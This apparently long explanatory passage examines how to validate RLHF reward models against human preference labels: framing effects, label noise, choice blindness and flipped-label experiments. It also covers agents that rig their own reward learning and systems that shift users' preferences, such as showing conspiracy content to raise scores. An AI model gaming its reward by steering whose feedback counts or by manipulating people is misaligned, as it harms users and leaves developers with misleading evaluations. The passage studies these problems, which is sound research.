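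- They changed the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people slightly toward partial return. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" moved them toward regret by an amount that could be chance. Each group had nine people.

In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to steer people toward a third rule significantly moved them toward regret instead. Even researchers trying to control a question's effect could not always predict it.

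A closer fit between people's answers and the proxy's formula could mean that the answers now measure people's values better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they changed only how people turned their values into choices, not the values themselves. That is plausible here because everyone had learned the same points, which never changed. "Which path do you prefer?" is also vague. It could refer to the score so far or to the quality of the driving, so a more exact question may get a more exact answer. As an independent check, the researchers used people's choices to estimate the value of each object in the game, then tested how well a car would play if it relied on those estimates. In most conditions, choices from the influenced groups led to near-perfect play more often than choices from the uninfluenced group.

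The closer fit could also mean that the researchers had adjusted the target to the proxy. People moved toward whichever rule the researchers had picked. The two rules give opposite answers about some pairs, so they cannot both describe how those people were already choosing. Since the fit improves with either rule, the improvement is no evidence that the researchers picked the right one. In one condition, people taught to use partial return matched that rule much better but did worse on the independent check, because their choices led to worse estimates of the points than those of people who had no such teaching.

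The quality of the car's play is therefore better evidence than the fit. In ordinary use, a developer has no such check, because nobody gives labelers the true values beforehand. If labelers learn to judge by the proxy's rule and the developer then tests the proxy on their labels, a high agreement score may show only that the teaching worked. Also testing the proxy on labels from people who never had the training would help, since a proxy that matches only the trained group has not captured how untrained people choose.

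*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) suggests another way to judge such influence. Participants compared pairs of clips of a self-driving car, one faster and one more cautious. Some had first watched a video of the car driving well, and others had watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who saw the crash favored the cautious clips more often than those who saw the car drive well. The difference was small but statistically significant, with 46 people in each group, although neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. Dandekar and colleagues treat such a video as legitimate if it represents how the car actually drives, and as manipulation if someone selected the footage to steer the answers.

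By that standard, a changed answer is an improvement when it comes from accurate and relevant information. The standard is useful for the car, because the car's ability is a matter of fact, but less useful for the driving game, because whether to judge a path by its points or by its decisions is not a fact about the path.

### One proxy, two results

Suppose a home cook helps test two reward models on 100 pairs of answers to her cooking questions. One answer in each pair is friendlier. In 50 pairs, both answers give exact quantities, and in the other 50, only the less friendly answer does. When the cook rates answers one at a time, she often overlooks missing quantities and judges by tone, but she easily notices the omission when she sees two answers side by side.

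In the 50 pairs where both answers give quantities, she prefers the same answer whether she rates or compares, choosing the friendlier one in 45 pairs and the plainer one in 5. In the other 50, she rates the friendlier answer higher in 40, but when she compares the two she picks the answer with quantities every time.

The tone model always gives the friendlier answer a higher score. The quantities model scores an answer with quantities above one without, and compares tone only if both answers have quantities.

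| | Agreement with her ratings (100 pairs) | Agreement with her comparisons (100 pairs) | Agreement on pairs where both methods give the same answer (60 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone model | 85% | 45% | 75% |
| Quantities model | 55% | 95% | 92% |

If the pass mark is 75%, the tone model passes under ratings and fails under comparisons, while the quantities model does the reverse.

A developer might choose the format closest to actual use, but which format that is depends on the moment of use they have in mind. A chatbot usually shows one answer at a time, which favors ratings. But the cook will notice the missing quantities once she starts weighing flour, which favors comparisons.

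### Requiring agreement across several methods

A developer who doesn't want to pick a format could require the proxy to pass under all of them. This would also prevent a developer from passing a proxy by choosing a convenient format. Both of the cook's reward models would fail this test, since the tone model's lower score is 45% and the quantities model's is 55%.

It also limits how well any proxy can do. If a proxy has one fixed ranking, it can match only one of two opposite answers about the same pair. Suppose two methods give opposite answers on a share *c* of the pairs. The proxy can earn at most two matches on each of the remaining pairs and exactly one on each conflicting pair, so

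$$\text{score}_1 + \text{score}_2 \le 2(1-c) + c = 2 - c$$

and the lower score can be no higher than 1 − *c*/2. The cook's methods conflict on 40 of 100 pairs, so no proxy can score above 80% under both. This ceiling has nothing to do with random wobble, and repeating the questions would not raise it. A developer could let the proxy know which format a label came from, and it might then match both. But best-of-*N* selection still needs a single ranking to decide which answer the cook receives.

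Before blaming the format for a conflict, the developer needs to know how often people contradict themselves within one format. When Zhao and colleagues included repeated items in a session, individual experts repeated their earlier judgment 78% to 93% of the time. If an expert's ratings and comparisons agreed on 80% of pairs, ordinary inconsistency might explain all of the disagreement.

The methods also need to differ in ways that could change the result. Three comparison screens that differ only in button color would probably produce the same preferences, but that would be little evidence of how the cook would rate the answers.

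### Counting only preferences that no frame reverses

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a stricter rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They describe a choice by the set of available options, *X*, and a *frame*, *d*. The frame is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but has no bearing on which option is better for the person, such as the order of the options. *C*(*X*, *d*) stands for the options the person is willing to choose from *X* under frame *d*. They then define a relation, *P*\*:

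$$x \mathrel{P^*} y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ in which both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are available}$$

Option *x* ranks above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when she could have *x*, whatever the frame. The relation applies to choices, so using it on ratings requires treating a higher rating as choosing that response and equal ratings as being willing to choose either.

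If we treat rating and comparing as two frames, *P*\* ranks 60 of the cook's pairs and leaves 40 unranked. She gives a definite answer about each of those 40 in either format, so she isn't indifferent, but her answer depends on the format. Since neither answer counts as her preference, the developer has nothing to test the proxy against on those pairs.

Leaving those pairs out changes the result. On the remaining 60, the tone model scores 75% and the quantities model 92%, so both pass. The two models disagree on 50 of the original 100 pairs. Those pairs would have been the most useful to the developer for seeing how the models differ, but only 10 of them are still in the test.

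*P*\* cannot go in a circle as long as people always choose something, even from sets of more than two options. Suppose it ranked *A* above *B*, *B* above *C* and *C* above *A*. Someone offered all three could not choose *B* because *A* is there, *C* because *B* is there, or *A* because *C* is there, so she would have nothing left to choose. Without circles, some set of scores will match all of the rankings in *P*\*. A proxy can therefore get every ranked pair right, but many proxies could do so while disagreeing about everything else. A developer who collects only pairwise comparisons has no guarantee that a proxy can match them all, because a person can choose in a circle when she never sees all three options together.

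The number of pairs that can be ranked depends heavily on how the rule treats ties. If one person had given all the labels for the 500 pairs that Bansal and colleagues studied, *P*\* would rank only the 27.3% where the same response won in both formats. Bernheim and Rangel also define a looser relation, which ranks *x* above *y* if the person is willing to choose *y* only when she is equally willing to choose *x*, and at least once chooses *x* but not *y*. A tie in one format then no longer cancels a win in the other. About 72% of the pairs would have a ranking, 13% would be ties in both formats, and only the 14.2% that reversed would have no ranking. However, the looser relation can contain cycles, such as *x* above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*, and then no set of scores would match all of its rankings.

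Random variation in a person's answers is a further problem, because *P*\* requires that she never choose *y*. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time has only a 22% chance of giving it ten times in a row. Applied literally, the rule would discard most close pairs because of stray answers unrelated to the frame. It could be made workable by asking several times under each frame and comparing the usual answers.

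Adding frames can only remove rankings, so a determined tester might find a wording that unsettles almost any close preference. Bernheim and Rangel allow for this by excluding choices a person made while misunderstanding her options, if there is evidence of the misunderstanding besides the choice itself. If the cook's eye movements showed that she never looked for the quantities when rating an answer, the developer might discard those ratings and rely on her comparisons. All 100 pairs would then have a ranking, and the tone model would fail. But if she had noticed the missing quantities and still rated the friendlier answer higher, the developer would not have this reason to discard her ratings.

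Without such evidence, the score covers only the remaining pairs, which are probably easier. Bansal and colleagues found that, when workers' ratings favored one response in a pair, the two ratings were closer if the comparisons did not favor the same response. Like a test on strong preferences alone, this test leaves out the close decisions that best-of-*N* selection often involves.

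## Would the usual accuracy check notice if the labels were not real preferences?

Most preference datasets contain one answer to each question, asked in one way, so a developer has to rely on the agreement score to reveal bad labels. That score can miss them. Experiments show that a reward model can do almost as well on new comparisons when more than half of its training labels are effectively random.

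### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labelers' answers into four kinds. Their examples come from PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale and sometimes rated the same response more than once.

| Kind of answer | One person's ratings of the same response | How to recognize it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | Ratings swing widely on content that gives no reason for a preference | Drop it or give it less weight |
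| Constructed preference | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Ratings change with the wording, or with which consideration comes to mind | Ask a better question |
| Measurement artifact | 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the prompt | An obvious failure gets a decent rating | Fix the task or screen the labelers |
| Genuine preference | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a statement about insurrection | Ratings are steady, or vary moderately on a subject people care about | Train on it |

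To test whether labels reflect real preferences, a developer can repeat questions, reword them, change their order, or ask several questions about the same value. None of these checks would reveal that one labeler consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. To find that out, the developer would have to interview the labelers or compare how different groups use the word.

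Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of these problems in two datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). For PluriHarms, 100 people rated 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. In each dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. By that measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

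Both figures are uncertain. When Ghafouri and colleagues repeated the PRISM count on a wider pool of nearly 44,000 pairs, the rate was 55%. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. In four of those pairs, the researchers themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, a person rated that prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected, so over two-fifths of the "inconsistencies" may be people noticing a real difference.

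The other three pairs are a better test, because each pair is the same request worded two ways. In 47 of 281 cases (16.7%), a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given the same response from the same model two ratings at least 15 points apart. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one genuine preference. The 57% share of non-attitudes can't be generalized to all of PRISM's ratings, because they selected these cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, partly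 because they could not imagine such a preference. But people gave these ratings during whole conversations, so someone's reason for a rating may have come from elsewhere in the conversation.

### Does removing inconsistent people help?

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects judgments of harm. For each person in PluriHarms, they measured how much that person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or child harm, compared with random sets of prompts. People with below-average variation on this measure rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. If inconsistency were only random scatter, the two groups should have had similar average ratings.

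They also simulated panels of five people who decided by majority whether a prompt's harm was above 50. They report that removing the more inconsistent people flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, however, the verdict flips on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11%, when panels are drawn only from the more consistent half, and on another 11 prompts when panels are drawn only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to combine the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

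A changed verdict is not necessarily a better one, because ratings can vary within a theme without being conflicting answers to the same question. Li and colleagues generated prompts at many levels of harm and aimed to take 84% of them from the middle of the range, where they expected disagreement. A rater who judges each prompt on its details should therefore give varied ratings within a theme. Giving every privacy prompt an 80 would look more consistent, but it might mean the rater was paying less attention. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering for this kind of consistency would improve a reward model.

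### Choices that people don't notice losing

We might expect a labeler who really prefers one response to notice if someone swaps it for the other. Psychologists have tested this by asking people to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly handing them the one they rejected, and asking them to explain their choice. In the original experiments, people noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. This failure to notice is called *choice blindness*.

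In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the experiment to chatbot responses. Fifty people each chose the better response in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked them to explain why. In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), they gave a reason without objecting. One person had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. The swapped response wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate.

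This result does not show that the original labels were wrong. The swap came after the choice, when an ordinary labeling system would already have stored the original choice. The page also showed only one response. The count included only explicit objections, so anyone who noticed the swap but said nothing counted as fooled. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation described the response the person had chosen, which suggests that some memory of the original judgment remained.

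The experiment casts doubt on using people's explanations to check their labels. In 21% of the swaps, people justified a response they had not chosen by citing details found only in that response, and a developer reading those explanations would have found them sensible.

AI judges had related problems. When Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had chosen the response they had rejected, nine almost always objected. But some of the nine apparently relied on rereading their earlier reasoning. When Wu removed that reasoning, the share of false statements that one of them, DeepSeek-R1, accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

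### Corrupting labels on purpose

Wu next tested the accuracy check directly, using HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose between pairs of assistant responses. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the 160,800 training comparisons, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on 8,552 comparisons that kept their original labels.

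Flipping 10% of the training labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Flipping 20% lowered it by 2.5 points, and flipping 30% by 4.5. Accuracy fell to chance, a drop of 17.4 points, only when 50% of the labels were flipped, which left them with no information.

Flipping 30% of labels changes as many of them as replacing 60% with coin tosses, since half the tosses would match the original label. So 60% of the labels could have recorded no preference at all, and the developer would have seen accuracy fall by less than five points.

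The *reward margin*, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, was much more sensitive. It halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and about 33% for a larger one. With 30% flipped, the smaller model disagreed with the clean model about the winner in about 20% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 4.5 points because about 12% of pairs went from right to wrong while 8% went from wrong to right.

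*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) had already reported a similar pattern across four datasets and four language models. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5, so they became less certain but usually preferred the same response.

Wu also tested the reward models in best-of-*N* selection. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The benefit of selection shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared when half were flipped. Yet the scores each reward model gave its selections rose with *N*, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

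The usual accuracy check would have caught the total loss at 50%, because accuracy was at chance there too. The damage is harder to detect at 10% to 30%, where selection got worse but accuracy changed little. The "gold" judge of the selected responses was another reward model, the one trained on clean labels, so the experiment measured how far the corrupted models departed from the clean one. People might have judged the responses differently.

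### Why the order survives

Suppose 80% of people prefer response *A* to response *B*, and then a random 30% of their labels are flipped. The share of labels favoring *A* becomes

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores equals the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of *A*'s share to *B*'s. The gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 when *A*'s share is 80%, and ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49 when it is 62%.

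| Labels flipped | Labels favoring *A* | Gap between scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

*A* stays ahead until half the labels are flipped. The agreement score depends only on which response is ahead, so with enough data it would not change before that point. The gap halves when about 22% of the labels are flipped, which is between the figures for Wu's two models.

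Real accuracy falls a little, because data are limited and some preferences are close. With 30% of labels flipped, a 55% preference looks like 52%, which takes about six times as many labels to distinguish from a tie. Errors concentrated on close pairs do more harm. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model's ranking changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the flipped pairs had the largest margins. People's answers are least steady on close pairs, so a test that spreads flips evenly across pairs may understate the damage.

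Smaller gaps matter more for some uses than for others. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would not change best-of-*N* selection, because the order would stay the same. In reinforcement learning, halving all the gaps has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the original language model. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that strength of preference also matters when a system must choose between a safe, mediocre option and one that is usually better but occasionally disastrous.

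Checking the reward model's *calibration*, meaning how accurate its probabilities are, might not reveal the problem either. On one dataset, Shen and colleagues found that calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when they flipped 30% of the labels. Presumably the model trained on the original labels was too confident, and the noise made it more cautious.

Wu's test also used labels that had not been flipped, whereas in practice a developer's held-out labels come from the same process as the training labels. If 30% of the test labels were flipped too, a reward model that matches 63% of the original labels would score about 55%, and a perfect one would score only 70%. A score of 55% might worry the developer, but without repeated answers from the same people, the developer couldn't tell whether the model or the labels were bad.

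### Errors that lean one way

Systematic labeling errors can reverse a preference, while random errors only weaken it. Suppose 60% of people who read two responses carefully prefer the shorter one, but in 30% of comparisons the labeler skims and picks the longer one. The shorter response then wins only 0.7 × 60%, or 42%, of the labels. With this much skimming, it would win a majority only if more than about 71% of careful readers preferred it. If the skimming labelers had chosen at random instead, the shorter response would still have won, with 57% of the labels.

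A proxy that repeats the labelers' mistake would score better on held-out labels from the same people. On pairs like this one, a proxy that always picks the longer response scores 58%, while one that picks the response careful readers prefer scores 42%. The developer would keep the worse proxy, and more labels of the same kind would only make its lead look more certain.

The reworded prompts in PluriHarms show both kinds of error. For a pair asking how to find weaknesses in an app, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but ratings moved in both directions, so the average barely changed, from 48.2 to 49.3. For the reactor pair, 24% changed their rating by that much, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. A proxy fitted to ratings of the first wording would learn a harsher standard than one fitted to ratings of the second, and adding raters would not remove the difference.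 Some raters may have seen a real difference in danger between the two requests, which Ghafouri and colleagues had judged equivalent.

Even random label errors can make a reward model depend more on irrelevant features. In Wu's experiment, flipping 30% of the labels made them less informative about quality, and the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29.

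The accuracy check can detect a shared error only if the test labels come from a source where that error is absent or weaker. A developer could pay a second group to read a few hundred pairs slowly and label them. The developer could then compare the proxy's score on these labels with its score on the ordinary ones. A much lower score on the second group's labels would suggest that the proxy had learned the first group's habits, though the two groups might also want different things.

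### Is this more than ordinary noise?

One reply is that developers can fit richer models of noise. For example, they can add a number to the Bradley-Terry formula for each labeler's reliability, so that careless labelers count for less. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but object that an answer with no information needs different treatment from one that is informative only under a particular wording.

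Any noise model can correct an error only if the data contain some way to separate it from the preference. A habit of clicking on the left is easy to remove because the side each response appears on is random and unrelated to quality. But if every labeler favors longer responses when skimming, a model that adjusts for each labeler's reliability cannot distinguish that habit from a real preference for length.

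A second reply is that variation is often real information about a weak preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. Some non-attitudes are harmless. If everyone tosses a coin between two equally good greetings, the reward model learns to score them about equally, as it should. Coin tosses do more damage when mixed with firm opinions. If half the labelers choose *A* 90% of the time and the other half toss coins, 70% of the labels favor *A*. The reward model cannot distinguish this from a mild preference that everyone shares.

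Inattention is a simpler explanation than either constructed preferences or non-attitudes. The person who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have been tired. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks, and that they depend on wording and content. The reworded pairs about reactors and software produced far more large changes than an easy pair about the education of bank executives, where only 5% of people changed by more than 30 points. But people may also skim technical prompts more than easy ones, so this pattern does not rule out inattention. The agreement score is the same whatever the cause, but the remedy differs, because clearer instructions may help someone who misread the question but won't help someone who has no preference.

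### What else to measure

The cheapest extra measurement is to repeat some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label task at 50 cents a label adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Rewording some items would help show whether the answers depend on the wording. A "no preference" button would also help, since survey answers change a great deal when people can say they don't know.

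*Response times* offer another kind of evidence. People usually take longer over close choices, as they did when choosing kidney recipients. Psychologists often describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers noisy evidence for each option until one side reaches a threshold. A strong preference gets there quickly and a weak one wanders. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use an equation that follows from this model:

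$$\text{strength of preference} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average response time}}$$

A choice of *A* counts as +1 and a choice of *B* as −1, and time is in units set by the model. The strength is the gap between scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. An 80% preference has an average choice of 0.6 and an average time of about 0.216, which gives 1.39 again. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) also bases its estimates on this ratio.

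Sun and colleagues apply the equation to a reward model that is given a few choices by a new kind of person and predicts the next one. They prove that a simple version of this model cannot always recover the person's preferences from choices alone, however many it is given. It can if it is also given response times, averaged over many people with the same preferences. The proof covers only this type of reward model, so choices alone may be sufficient in other cases. For example, if the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly, a choice rate of 80% is enough to calculate a gap of 1.39.

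Sun and colleagues also tested the idea on data from 42 people choosing between foods. For people who were not in the training data, using response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model was given 16 earlier choices, and from 58.1% to 60.5% when it was given four.

In principle, response times could also help identify corrupted labels. When 62% of labels favor *A*, the cause may be a weak preference, or an 80% preference with 30% of the labels flipped. Under the drift-diffusion model, people with the weak preference would take about 13% longer on average. That gap is small compared with ordinary variation in reading speed and response length, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare times only within similar groups, such as answers from the same person. In their simulations, a reward model trained this way matched the standard one with 61% to 83% of the data, but they had no response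 times from real labelers.

They also propose a score for strength, which the agreement score leaves out. This score, the *Pearson distance correlation*, compares the sizes of the reward model's gaps with those of the true gaps and ignores which response is ahead. A value of 1 means that the gaps are perfectly proportional, and 0 means that the model has learned nothing about strength. The true gaps are known only in simulations, so a developer working with real people would have to estimate them.

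Response speed is also ambiguous, because someone with no view may click at once. Under the drift-diffusion model, that fast click would count as a strong preference. Asking the same question again helps. A person who answers quickly and keeps changing her answer is probably not expressing a strong preference, while one who answers slowly and changes it may be facing a close choice.

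## How can a system raise its score by changing the person?

Label noise is usually unrelated to the system under test. But when a system keeps learning from people while it serves them, its actions affect the answers it gets. It can then score well by giving people more of what they want, or by leading them to give answers that are easier to satisfy.

### A child who picks which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for an *agent*, a system that chooses actions to earn as much reward as it can. A *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to what happens, and a reward model is a learned estimate of that rule. The agent in this paper learns the reward function while optimizing for it, rather than learning it first.

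The example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. Banking is easier to do well in, so she would earn 10 points by a banker's standards but only 1 by a doctor's. She asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. In an AI system, the parents' answers would be human feedback and the child would be the system collecting it. How much her choice of parent matters depends on what the parents would say:

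| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing a parent | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "banker" or both say "doctor", with equal probability | None, because either parent gives the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | None on average, but it decides her career whenever the parents disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor" | It decides her career | Riggable |

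Learning is *riggable* if the agent's behavior can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. When the child knows that her mother will say "banker", she can secure the 10 points by asking her mother, and so choose her goal while appearing to learn it.

Learning is *unriggable* if that average stays the same whatever the agent does. Let π be a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, and let *h* be a complete record of what the agent did and observed. If *e*(*h*) is the average reward function the agent holds after *h*, then learning is unriggable when

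$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h) \quad\text{is the same for every policy } \pi$$

The full definition also requires this to hold from every later point in the process. With the coin tosses, the average is half banker and half doctor, whichever parent the child asks.

Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not alter it. The coin-toss example fails this stricter condition. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of banking if she asks her mother and of medicine if she asks her father. The same facts about the world can't make both conclusions right, so her choice of parent must have determined which one she reached.

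An agent that can rig its learning may accept a pointless loss. Suppose the child loses one point by either career's standards if she asks her mother. She still asks her mother, because 9 points as a banker is better than 1 point as a doctor. A banker would say she should have asked her father and kept all 10 points, and a doctor would also say she wasted a point. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy never accepts such a loss when learning is unriggable.

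### Why a steady average is not enough

In another of their examples, an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide its color, and it normally earns a point if that color wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch so that it earns the point if the other color wins, without changing which side it plays. Whether or not it flips the switch, there is a 50% chance that the point will depend on white winning and a 50% chance that it will depend on black winning, so the learning is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to flip the switch and lose.

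A developer who checked only whether the agent had pushed its goals in one direction on average would find nothing wrong. The same problem could arise with people. A recommender that turned a thousand jazz fans into rock fans and a thousand rock fans into jazz fans would leave its users' average taste unchanged.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid version of the career problem. Money lay one step away in one direction and a stethoscope one step in the other. Taking the money earned 10 points under the banker's reward function, taking the stethoscope earned 1 point under the doctor's, and each step subtracted 0.1 points. The standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it reached. If it asked neither, it used an even mix of the two reward functions. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct, which let them compare the score the agent gave itself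 with its true score.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own reward function | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Agent that always uses the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Two separate coin tosses | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both the same, equal chance of each | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

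When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent never asks. Asking would leave it with a goal worth at most 1 point, while the even mix gives it half of the banker's 10 points for taking the money. With the coin tosses, it asks the father because he is closer, and scores badly whenever the mother would have disagreed. In both cases, a developer who compared only the agents' own scores would pick the standard agent, although it does much worse by the correct standard.

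Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell whether a reward function came from a riggable process just by looking at the function the agent ends up maximizing. A developer also has to know how the feedback would have differed if the agent had acted differently.

### The answer people would have given anyway

Their remedy is to tie the reward function to an event that the agent cannot affect. Suppose the instruction is to maximize whatever reward someone wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can only find out what was written. If the instruction refers to a note that someone will write an hour from now, the agent can write the note itself. The developer can make this version safe by asking for the reward that someone *would* have written in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note contains no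 information about what the person would have written.

The method works for any learning process. The developer picks a default policy, and the correct reward function in each possible world is the one the learning process would have produced there under that policy. In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother. The agent in the last column of the table can still ask the father or skip both parents, but neither choice changes which reward function is correct. It skips both parents when it already knows what the mother would say, and it asks the father, who is closer, when the two always agree. It walks to the mother when her answer is uncertain and the father's would not reveal it.

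Applied to a validation test, the remedy would score a system against the preferences people would have had without it, the *no-system baseline*. A developer would have to estimate those preferences, because nobody observes them directly in people who have used the system. The result also depends on the default. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been correct, and there is no mathematical reason to favor either parent.

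Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, developers would have to settle in advance exactly what counts as a parent and what counts as asking, which would leave them less room to correct mistakes they discovered later.

### When the person changes

The parents in the career example never change their minds. The child only chooses whose answer will count, much as a chatbot might ask for a rating only after its good answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when the person giving the answers also changes.

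They start from the *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical description of a system that acts one step at a time. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and one fixed reward function. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, allows the reward function to change. It has five components:

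- *S* is the set of states the outside world can be in. For a video site, a state might include which videos are available.
- Θ (theta) is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in. A single cognitive state, θ, covers everything that affects how she judges the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and moods.
- *A* is the set of actions the system can take.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that the world moves to state *s*′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, if the system takes action *a* when they are in *s* and θ.
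- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the reward that the person gives to that step when she judges it from cognitive state θ.

The important difference is the subscript on *R*, which allows one step to receive several rewards. The person can judge a step from cognitive states she is not in when it happens. For example, a sober person may have a firm view about what a friend should do if she gets drunk and asks the friend for her car keys.

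Carroll and colleagues include beliefs and moods in θ because methods that learn from human choices pick them up along with preferences. If a woman stops choosing long articles because she is tired, a reward model fitted to her choices will change just as it would if her taste had changed. A change in θ is therefore not always a change of preference in the strict sense.

To define *influence*, they compare the system's policy with a policy of inaction, written π_noop, which does nothing at every step. If θ₀, θ₁ and so on are the person's cognitive states over *H* steps, then a policy π influences the person when

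$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

People's preferences change even without a system's influence, so a change over time is not enough to show that a system caused it. A teenager's musical taste may be very different at 25, whatever app she uses. Influence can also keep a preference the same. If a reader would have dropped a view but her news feed kept her from doing so, the feed has influenced her, even though she gives the same answer every month. A retest would make her preference look stable.

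The definition counts even the smallest difference in probabilities as influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences relative to a baseline policy. Comparing probabilities can also miss changes that cancel out. The chess agent has an even chance of either goal with or without the switch, so by this definition the switch has no influence on its goals. To detect the influence, an evaluator would also have to record which color the agent was playing.

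What counts as doing nothing may also be unclear, since a video site, for example, has to show something on its front page. In one of their examples, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Ten steps of conspiracy content

Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his original state. Bob's two cognitive states give opposite rewards:

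| Bob's cognitive state | Reward for showing the content | Reward for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | +10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

The original Bob wants the system never to show him the content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the conspiracy theorist wants the system always to show it, even if he stops being one. Carroll and colleagues call this case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. If one policy were best according to all of them, a developer could choose it without deciding which of Bob's preferences should count.

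Suppose Bob starts in his original state and the system shows him the content at all ten steps. Scoring each step by his preferences at that moment gives

$$-100 + 9 \times 100 = +800$$

Only the first step is unwelcome to Bob, because the content has changed him by the second. The total for all ten steps is 10 × (−100), or −1,000, if the original Bob judges them, and 10 × 100, or +1,000, if the Bob at the end does.

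| Whose preferences count | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | +800 | +100 |
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | +100 |
| Bob's at the end | +1,000 | +100 |

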